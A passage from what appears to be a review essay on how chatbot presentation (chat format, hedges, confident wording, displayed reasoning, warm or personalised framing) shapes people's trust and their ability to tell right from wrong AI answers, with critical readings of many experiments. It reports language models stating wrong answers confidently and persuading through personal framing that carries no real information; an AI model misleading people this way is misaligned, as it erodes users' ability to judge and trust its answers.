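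That last finding complicates the explanation based on suspicion of machines. If chat worked only by making a machine seem less mechanical, it should have done little for a professor. People may respond to the format of a live exchange whoever they are talking to, which would also fit the high ratings for forum posts in Poland. The information about sunscreen was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been equally impressed by incorrect information.

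### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

A chatbot may also correct misinformation better than a written article. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,432 American voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election. It tested prebunking, which refutes a false claim before people encounter it in full. One of the rumours was that enough non-citizens were registered in Arizona to affect the result there.

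About 90% of participants talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. The researchers used GPT-4o for both. To match the main content, they gave the chatbot the text of the articles and a script that took people through each rumour. In each format, some participants received the prebunking material and others unrelated material about voting. Everyone then read real articles spreading the rumours.

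Across the article and chatbot formats combined, prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. About a week later, after the election, the effect was 0.20 points. Linegar and colleagues report that the article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, though before the vote the chatbot had a larger estimated effect on trust in elections.

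This is weak evidence that the formats are equally effective. Only 624 people were in the article group, including those who read unrelated material. Judging from the reported margin of error for the combined effect, the formats would have to differ by about 0.47 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is larger than the effect of prebunking itself, so the experiment could have missed a substantial advantage for either format. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a more expensive chatbot is necessary when an article can present the same facts.

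*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tailored conversation reduced conspiratorial beliefs much more than a general list of facts did. One experiment ran within 11 days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and another about a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. The main analyses covered 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial beliefs about these events.

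Participants first explained what they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Half then talked for at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue against the conspiracy theory using evidence. A quarter read 15 checked facts about the event, with sources, and the rest debated with the chatbot about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| Reduction in belief (points out of 100) | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
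|---|---|---|
| Tailored conversation, compared with cats or dogs | 6.95 | 7.48 |
| Tailored conversation, compared with the list of facts | 5.60 | 6.48 |
| List of facts, compared with cats or dogs (implied by the rows above) | 1.35 | 1.00 |

The list's effect was therefore less than a fifth of the conversation's. The conversation's advantage was less consistent on other questions. It reduced belief in a cover-up significantly more than the list did in the Kirk experiment, but the difference narrowly missed significance in the Trump experiment (p = .054). The conversation did not raise trust in the official explanation significantly more than the list did in either experiment.

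In the Trump experiment, 32 people also quit the tailored conversation partway through, while nobody quit the list of facts. Costello and colleagues cautiously counted those who quit as unchanged. Under an even harsher assumption, the conversation's advantage over the list was no longer certain in the Trump experiment, though it held in the Kirk experiment.

The chat and the list in these experiments differed in more than format. The chatbot responded to each person's reasons and tried to persuade them, while everyone who read the list saw the same neutral facts. Chatbot users also spent an average of about seven minutes in discussion. A better comparison for the conversation would be a written reply addressed to the same reasons. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a single message of this kind kept about 79% of a full conversation's effect on conspiracy beliefs, though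 the true figure could plausibly lie between 58% and 101%. This suggests that much of the advantage over a general list comes from addressing what the person believes, and that the back-and-forth adds comparatively little.

### When chat has an advantage

The experiments differ in whether the information was right.

| Experiment | What it compared | Accuracy of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Anderl and colleagues | ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia | Half accurate, half with errors |
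| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Chat, article or forum | Half true, half false |
| Liao and Sundar | More or less conversational chatbot | Always false |
| German sunscreen experiment | Gradual chat or static text | Always accurate |
| Linegar and colleagues | Chatbot or article | Accurate corrections |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Tailored conversation or list of facts | Arguments against conspiracy theories, accuracy not varied |

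Only the first two experiments could measure discernment. Both suggest that chat reduces it, although the evidence for typed chat is mixed in one and depends on two false texts in the other. When the words are the same, a chat format seems to do little to help users judge the information, and it may make mistakes harder to spot. The experiments measured credibility ratings, so they don't show how often people would act on a mistake.

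Chat has a clearer advantage when it changes the information the reader gets. A reader who wonders about a particular claim may find nothing about it in a list of 15 facts, whereas a chatbot can address it directly. This advantage depends on the chatbot being right. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot wrongly claimed in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered, and seven of those conversations were with people who held conspiratorial beliefs. Costello and colleagues also warn that people could use the same method to spread conspiracy theories.

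Designers may be able to tailor answers without presenting them as a conversation. A system could ask what the user wants to know and why, then answer on a plain page that addresses those points. The results for single tailored messages suggest that such a page could keep most of the persuasive effect of a correction. These experiments did not test whether such a page would also help people notice when the system is wrong.

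## Confident wording, hedges and length

An answer can sound confident even on a plain page without chat bubbles. Readers who can't check an answer look for clues in the text, such as how assertive, fluent and long it is, and whether it shows its reasoning. A hedge is a phrase such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" that weakens a claim. Unlike a fixed persona, hedges can vary from one answer to the next, so they could help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

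People rely on an answer much more when it opens with confident wording. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Chance could therefore explain the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the difference between 4% and 96%.

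### Model confidence and reader confidence

Steyvers and colleagues studied 301 American participants and three models, now several generations old, to measure the calibration and discrimination gaps between readers and models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the chosen letter's share as the model's confidence. Trivia questions have no fixed options, so they showed GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" relative to "false".

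Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's explanations, but not these probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, described below.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
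|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE), GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error (ECE), PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error (ECE), GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination (AUC), GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination (AUC), PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination (AUC), GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. The calibration gap was large for the two multiple-choice models, mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy, but it was only 0.02 for GPT-4o.

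The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimation. The researchers selected questions from across the range of model confidence, so many were hard for the models. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but 85% of the full set. A reader with sensible expectations for ordinary questions would look overconfident on this selection. The question selection doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because AUC doesn't depend on average confidence.

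### From a probability to a phrase

Steyvers and his co-authors illustrate their method with a multiple-choice question whose right answer is A. The model chooses C with a confidence of 0.46. This number would result if the model gave C a raw probability of 0.414 and the four letters together 0.90, with the rest going to other text, since 0.414 / 0.90 = 0.46. The model then writes an ordinary explanation for C, and the reader, who sees only the explanation, puts the chance that C is right at 0.95.

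The researchers' rule for matching wording to confidence uses two cut-offs, which for GPT-3.5 were 0.65 and 0.75:

- up to 0.65: "I am not sure that the answer is..."
- between 0.65 and 0.75: "I am somewhat sure that the answer is..."
- above 0.75: "I am sure that the answer is..."

With the model's confidence at 0.46, the reader would see "I am not sure that the answer is C". Suppose this lowers the reader's estimate that C is right to 0.55 (an invented figure). The gap between the reader's estimate and the model's confidence then shrinks from 0.49 to 0.09. A reader who acts only on answers that seem at least 70% likely to be right would have accepted C before and would now check it.

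The phrase doesn't reveal that the answer is A, and its wording is the same at confidence levels of 0.30 and 0.64, although the second answer is much more likely to be right. A separate label with a number could show that difference.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations worded to convey low, medium or high confidence, regardless of the model's actual probability. The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matched its probability by keeping only the estimates for which the phrase fit the rule.

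Under this simulation, the calibration gap shrank by about 70% for GPT-3.5 and about half for PaLM 2. Readers of GPT-4o's answers ended up better calibrated than the model. The discrimination gap shrank by about 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 50% for GPT-4o, so readers recovered a substantial part of the information that ordinary explanations had hidden.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, against 0.694 for the best pair. Asking the model to express doubt also changed its arguments. On a question about what two carts share after they collide and stick together, the model correctly answered velocity in its ordinary explanation, but in a short hedged version it invented a reason for doubt and wrongly endorsed momentum. In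 a further experiment, the model instead rewrote its ordinary explanations in a more or less confident tone. The results were similar, so the changed arguments probably don't account for most of the improvement.

Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers but didn't give them better ones. It would be more useful to people who can look something up, ask an expert or put off the decision.

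### Longer explanations and displayed reasoning

The same experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were least confident in answers with no explanation, more confident in those with a short one, and most confident in those with a long one.

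Long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no difference. Length seems to have raised their confidence in both right and wrong answers.

Many chatbots now also show the steps by which they apparently reached an answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict which job candidates a company had hired. Participants made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI had the same information, each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also knew how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. The AI lacked this information, and the researchers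 told participants so.

In the later rounds, when participants had information the AI lacked, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. This greater agreement reduced the benefit of the extra information, which raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. In the first rounds, when the AI had as much information as participants and was the better judge, reasoning also raised agreement, which slightly improved accuracy.

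Brief and extensive reasoning had much the same effect on agreement, even though length affected confidence in the other experiment. The two measures can differ because a longer explanation may raise someone's estimate from 70% to 75% without changing their decision. People may also care more about whether an answer gives any reasons than about how many it gives.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested displayed reasoning in a fact-checking task with 68 participants. Each participant entered six factual questions and saw the model's answers with its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or flawed, and ended with a statement of certainty, a statement of doubt or neither. For example, when asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the model correctly answered no, but the flawed reasoning first placed Miami in California.

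| | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 4.09 | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 3.81 | 86% |
| Statement of certainty | 4.14 | 96% |
| No statement | 3.97 | 91% |
| Statement of doubt | 3.75 | 84% |

A single sentence about certainty changed acceptance by 12 points, more than the 8-point effect of a factual mistake in the reasoning. Several participants said they used the reasoning to check the answer. But in the Miami example the answer was right, so rejecting it because of flawed reasoning or a statement of doubt would be underreliance. The experiment varied the quality of the reasoning but not the accuracy of the answers, so it can't show whether displayed reasoning helps people catch wrong answers.

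It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when participants clicked a button. With about 23 people per format, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a small experiment that did vary whether the AI's answers were right. High-school graduates saw eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, four of which the AI had answered correctly. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right.

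| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

In the study by Palod and his co-authors, full reasoning raised discernment as much as two-sided arguments did, and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures don't support the contrast the paper draws, in which reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them and only two-sided arguments improve their judgement. People did accept the fewest wrong answers when given two-sided arguments, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

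None of these differences is well established. With 25 people per group, the standard error of a difference in discernment between two groups is about 0.10, and the largest improvement over showing the answer alone was 0.15. The experiment gives more reason to test two-sided explanations in a larger trial than to conclude that displayed reasoning is useless.

Confident wording may also discourage people from looking for mistakes in an AI's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI's reasoning about a moral situation and said whether it contained an error. They reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when neutral and 40.5% when confident. Their agreement with the AI's verdict and their trust in it did not differ significantly between the three wordings.

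Park and colleagues interpret this as weaker scrutiny. However, participants reported errors in about 58% of flawed explanations on average, and all three figures for tone are well below that, so they must include sound explanations, in which any reported error was a false alarm. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors but no worse at spotting them.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

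*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of how hedges affect reliance on right and wrong answers. In this preregistered experiment, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and all of them could search the web. Most also saw answers with links to sources, presented as the output of a fictional AI search engine. These answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and were right on four of the eight questions.

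One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge was unrelated to whether the answer was right. A fourth group had no AI, and its figures in the table show how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

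| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Discernment | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Correct answers overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly raised participants' overall accuracy. The separate figures for right and wrong AI answers are exploratory, but they suggest that the gain came from reducing overreliance without increasing underreliance. The signal detection measure d′ rose from about 0.76 to 1.24, so participants who saw these hedges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more reluctant to agree.

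The hedges were random, so they couldn't have produced this improvement by themselves. They probably led people to better evidence. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges, so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful in general. The group without AI searched the web for almost every question and did best, but the AI used for comparison was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

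Kim and colleagues found that impersonal hedges had weaker effects than first-person hedges and did not significantly raise accuracy. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the advantage of first-person hedges is uncertain. People in the impersonal group agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, so they noticed these hedges too.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, versus 3.25 without them), but did not significantly change how trustworthy they rated it.

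### Disclaimers and an authoritative style

Users can't tell from a disclaimer, or from a description given before use, which answers to doubt. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a disclaimer about a chatbot's limitations with an authoritative writing style. The authoritative style raised trust, but the disclaimer had no detectable effect. A general warning at the start may not offset prose that sounds certain throughout.

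In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants generally found AI-written advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw, and trust in the advice averaged 3.94 out of 5 over 378 responses. Participants still rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 out of 5, so people may overestimate how much a warning affects them.

### When hedges don't track accuracy

The main objection to hedging is that it helps only if it is more common on wrong answers. If a chatbot hedges everything, readers will reject right answers along with wrong ones, or learn to ignore the hedges. A simple formula makes the point. If readers respond only to the hedges and can't check anything, then:

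Discernment = (share of unhedged answers followed − share of hedged answers followed) × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

The second bracketed term is zero when a chatbot hedges all of its answers, none of them or a random selection. The table uses invented figures in which readers follow 90% of unhedged answers and 50% of hedged ones. The third row uses hedging rates from current models.

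| Answers that carry a hedge | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discernment | Good decisions in 100, if 80% of answers are right | Good decisions in 100, if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 0 | 74 | 50 |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 11.1% of right, 24.7% of wrong | 85.6% | 80.1% | 0.05 | 72 | 53 |
| 20% of right, 80% of wrong | 82% | 58% | 0.24 | 74 | 62 |

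Hedging every answer from the 80% assistant leads readers to make 24 fewer good decisions in 100. Even the well-targeted hedges in the last row don't help that assistant's readers if rejecting a right answer is as harmful as following a wrong one. Its right answers so outnumber its wrong ones that half of the hedged answers are still right, so rejecting a hedged answer is as likely to be a mistake as to prevent one. Hedges become worthwhile for such an assistant when following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, or when they lead people to check answers rather than reject them.

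The rates in the third row come from *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of five openly available models, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The models answered 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" left out Geronimo's name. Human raters recorded whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge.

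The models gave three-quarters of their wrong answers without a hedge. Their wording was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). When a question lacked a key detail, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of these answers were wrong, compared with 39% for complete questions. Yet they hedged about as often when they were wrong on incomplete questions (27%) as when they were wrong on complete ones (22%).

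These results may not hold for every current model. Sadi and colleagues instructed the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging, and did not test the leading commercial systems. The models also differed. Gemma 4 left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super left 83%. But other evidence also suggests that models sound too certain. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Park and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that they used words such as "definitely" more often than hedges.

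One reply to the objection is that even a badly targeted hedge can be useful if it prompts people to check, as in the medical experiment. But people need the time and means to check, and the benefit may fade if most checks confirm the answer. Participants in that experiment saw only eight questions, too few to show whether they would eventually ignore the hedges.

Another reply is that a model's internal probabilities often indicate its accuracy better than its wording does. The probabilities that Steyvers and his co-authors extracted had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, but they used different models and questions from Sadi's. They suggest two reasons for this gap. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Also, once a model has produced an answer, it may continue with the text that best fits it, which is usually an argument for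 that answer.

If so, developers can improve the wording without first making the models more accurate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a training method that brought models' hedges closer to their internal uncertainty. A model trained this way would still word some errors confidently, because its internal confidence can be high when it is wrong.

Honest hedging might also reduce trust less than the medical experiment suggests. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that people can trust a system with imperfect knowledge if it communicates its uncertainty honestly. Kim's hedges were as common on right answers as on wrong ones, so her participants could not learn that hedges were worth heeding. Testing the argument would require people to use a system with well-targeted hedges long enough to discover that the hedges were usually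 justified.

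## Framing the same facts in different ways

Framing, like hedging, usually appears in the same text as the facts, so when readers change their minds, either the framing or the facts could be the cause.

To separate the effect of facts from the effect of their presentation, some researchers keep the arguments fixed and vary the frame, which shows how much the frame adds. Others keep the conversation but remove the facts, which shows whether the conversation can persuade people without them.

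### The same counterarguments in four versions

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on a budget for an invented city called Harborview. The city faces worsening floods and may build barriers that move when sensors predict a change in water level. Experts have assessed the project and recommend setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

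The assistant had instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same prepared counterarguments with every participant. It did not recommend a decision. In the plain version, each reply gave a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and a closing sentence that encouraged the participant to re-evaluate the budget. The warm version added emojis and greetings such as "Great question". A third version explained the bullet points with analogies and terms from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and a fourth combined these analogies and terms with the warm style.

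| Version | Confidence in experts before | Confidence after | Fall | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 | 60.3% |
| Warm | 66.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Background analogies | 67.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 | 54.2% |
| Warm with analogies | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 | 56.4% |

The plain version was the most persuasive. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, warmth alone reduced the fall in confidence by 7.7 points, and analogies alone reduced it by 7.6. Using both restored much of the lost persuasion, but the combined version did not differ significantly from either the plain version or the single-cue versions, so the recovery may have been only partial. The data better support the narrower claim that each cue's effect depended on whether the other was present (p = .014).

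However, the versions had no detectably different effect on whether people changed their approval to a rejection. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget now rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it now approved it. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of framing on decisions, because each version had only about 73 initial approvers. Two versions would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

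Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because every participant heard the experts first and then heard counterarguments from an AI. A human critic making the same points might have changed just as many minds. Participants also had nothing at stake and knew nothing about Harborview beforehand, which probably made them easier to sway.

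Trust ratings again did little to predict what people did. Neither warmth nor analogies changed the ratings significantly. Participants who said they were more familiar with AI terms such as "token" and "hallucination" rated the assistant as less honest and more biased, but were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it.

### Why extra framing might weaken an argument

Dilution may explain the weaker effect of the analogies. Psychologists have found that irrelevant information can weaken the effect of relevant information. This could happen if people average the strength of what they read instead of adding it up. Suppose a reader rates three good arguments 8 out of 10 each, for an average of 8. If the reader also counts an analogy to gardening as a fourth point and rates it 0, the average falls to 6, although the arguments haven't changed.

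The analogies lengthened the assistant's replies from 98 words to about 119. The extra words contained no information about the budget, so dilution is plausible. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a personal analogy from the effect of 21 more words. When the researchers added answer length to their statistical model, the effect of analogies alone shrank by about a third and was no longer significant. Because the analogies themselves added length, this adjustment may have removed part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. A better test would compare the analogies with a plain version that includes 21 words of impersonal filler.

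Dilution also leaves much of the pattern unexplained. The warm replies were no longer than the plain ones, yet they lost as much persuasive power. Adding analogies to the warm version lengthened it by the same 21 words without making it less persuasive. The researchers suggest three explanations but tested none of them. Personal references may have suited a warm assistant and seemed out of place from a neutral one. Praise and tailoring may have revealed an intent to persuade, or emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent.

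In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer. Those explanations were about the answer, whereas the added text here was about the reader. Extra text may therefore help or hurt persuasion depending on whether readers see it as a reason to believe the answer.

The experiment can't show whether any version improved calibration, because the budget had no correct answer. The plain version would have been the most helpful if the experts had exaggerated the risks, but the most harmful if they were right. The team had earlier found that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers. That doesn't contradict this result, because the earlier chatbot answered factual questions, while this one argued against advice people had already read.

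### Matching a person's style or circumstances

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that personal references made an AI's arguments more persuasive. Their 240 participants, all Americans who had invested in the stock market, ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The researchers chose real companies for which several rankings were defensible, and hid their names. Participants then discussed the companies with an assistant that argued for its own ranking, and ranked them again.

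The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation separately. Style-based personalisation matched the assistant's manner to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with an extravert. Context-based personalisation connected every reply to the participant's values and to a fact about their life, such as their job, age, income or household. All versions of the assistant used the same company data, order of argument and method of assigning a ranking.

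With context-based personalisation, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. They also moved closer to the assistant's ranking. To measure this, the researchers added up how many places apart each company stood in the two rankings:

Distance = Σ |place in one ranking − place in the other|

Someone who ranks the companies B, A, C while the assistant argues for A, B, C starts at a distance of 2, because A and B are each one place away. Adopting the assistant's ranking would move them 2 points. People moved an average of 1.48 points toward the assistant's ranking with context and 0.98 without it. The difference is equivalent to one more person in four swapping two neighbouring companies in the assistant's favour.

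Matching the participant's style had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking when the style matched (53.3% against 40.8%), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and on average they ended no closer to the assistant's view. Participants also noticed the style changes much less than the references to their lives, and a stronger match might have had a larger effect.

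Rahman and colleagues emphasise that context changed participants' decisions without changing their opinions of the assistant. Participants did not rate it as significantly more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy. They did feel more influenced by it (5.20 out of 7, against 4.46), but noticing the influence evidently didn't prevent it. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company complicate this account, because these ratings shifted toward the assistant's ranking by almost exactly the same amount with and without context. Personal references therefore reordered people's preferences without detectably changing how much they wanted to invest.

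The two experiments on personal references may disagree because they used different kinds of reference. One used analogies to people's hobbies, which are irrelevant to a flood budget. The other used details such as age and income, which matter to an investment because they affect how long a person can wait for a return and how much they can afford to lose. This context-based personalisation also changed which considerations the assistant emphasised, so readers could reasonably mistake the framing for a supporting reason.

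Apparent fit was still a poor reason to accept the assistant's ranking in this experiment, because the researchers assigned rankings in rotation, regardless of the participant's circumstances. An assistant that told a 60-year-old teacher why a ranking suited her age and job would have made an equally personal case for the opposite ranking if assigned it. This experiment can't measure overreliance either, but it shows that people responded more when the advice appeared to fit them, though that appearance carried no information about which ranking was better for them.

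### A friend's advice and the health department's

The experiment with community health workers in India did compare right and wrong advice. Two of its chatbots, the plain Info-Bot and the friend who passed on what Radhika said, were described earlier. A third, ASHA-Bot, quoted statistics about other workers. A fourth had the health department's emblem as its picture and began its answers with phrases such as "As per Health Department guidelines".

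The 61 workers first chose between pairs of chatbots. They chose the friend version in 53 of its 61 comparisons, the peer statistics version in 36, the plain version in 22 and the health department version in 11. They said the friend version felt like another health worker and would not judge them for asking about sensitive subjects. They described the department version as too formal and strict.

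Each worker then saw four mock-up conversations and said whether she would follow the advice. Two concerned routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine. In the other two, official guidance clashed with local pressures, such as a family objecting to a mother's wish to give birth in a health facility. In that example, the right advice was to keep counselling the family and the wrong advice was to stop. The table combines both kinds of question, using counts calculated from the percentages Wadhwa and colleagues report.

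| Source of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) | 0.29 |
| Statistics about peers | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) | 0.10 |
| A fellow worker | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | −0.09 |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0.82 |

Workers were worst at telling right advice from wrong with the friend, the most popular chatbot, and followed almost everything it told them. They were best at it with the health department's chatbot, which was the least popular. They rejected nearly all of its wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, so the formal voice did more than make them reluctant to agree. With the usual correction for small samples, d′ was about 2.5 for the health department and 0.8 for the plain version. This large change in sensitivity is unusual, since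 most of the presentation effects described so far look like changes in threshold.

The type of question mattered most for the peer statistics, where discernment fell from 0.30 on routine questions to −0.09 on contested ones. For the health department, discernment stayed near 0.8 on both types of question.

In interviews, some workers said the official style made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. Another explanation is that the department's name made the advice easier to check. These workers had trained on official guidance, so they could recognise a false statement about it, but they could not check what an unnamed colleague had said. The chatbot falsely told one worker that a child who misses a measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard this, but accepted it because a colleague had supposedly given the same advice, and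 thought it might be a new update.

On this explanation, the four frames gave users different evidence. "The guidelines require this" is a different claim from "a colleague did this," which can be true even when the advice is bad. The benefit of an official voice would also depend on what the user already knows. A patient with no medical training couldn't compare the advice with the real guidelines, and might follow a wrong answer more readily because it had the department's name on it.

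The difference is probably not due to chance, but the experiment was small. Each chatbot gave only 25 to 36 wrong answers, and the researchers did not balance individual questions perfectly across the chatbots. The paper also reports identical regression results for routine and contested questions, even though the percentages differ, so it is safer to rely on the counts. Workers saw a single reply from each conversation, and the official style might stop prompting them to reflect once they got used to it.

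Wadhwa and colleagues propose that a chatbot use the friendly voice while a worker is exploring a subject and the official voice when she is about to act. They also suggest combining the two by describing what a colleague did and adding that this matches the guidelines. Neither idea has been tested. Both would require the chatbot to mention the guidelines only when they support its answer, because a chatbot that mentioned them every time would sometimes claim official backing it didn't have.

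### Presenting AI as a risk or as progress

Framing can also apply to AI itself. In the two German experiments by Silva Luna and colleagues, described earlier, people read news articles that framed AI as either a risk or progress. The framing was never in a chatbot's answers. The first article reported that a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors had. One version emphasised the benefits of such systems, and the other emphasised uncertainty, possible harm and the question of who is accountable.

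When the article described the chatbot in neither human-like nor machine-like terms, the progress frame raised trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Under the risk frame, machine-like wording about precision and objectivity raised trust by 0.48 points. Combining the progress frame with machine-like wording raised it by only about 0.43 points, no more than either did alone. In the Harborview experiment, the combined effect of two cues also differed from the sum of their separate effects, although there each cue reduced persuasion when used alone.

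The effect was much weaker in the second experiment, in which participants read an article about AI and labour shortages, then asked a chatbot about devices that connect the brain to a computer. The frame's direct effect on trust was not significant, at an estimated 0.11 points, and the indirect gain from reduced fear was about 0.05 points, too little to matter in practice. The effect may have been weaker because the chatbot's replies gave people something more specific to judge. Participants only gave ratings, so neither experiment shows whether the frames affected how they responded to wrong information.

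### Taking the facts out of the conversation

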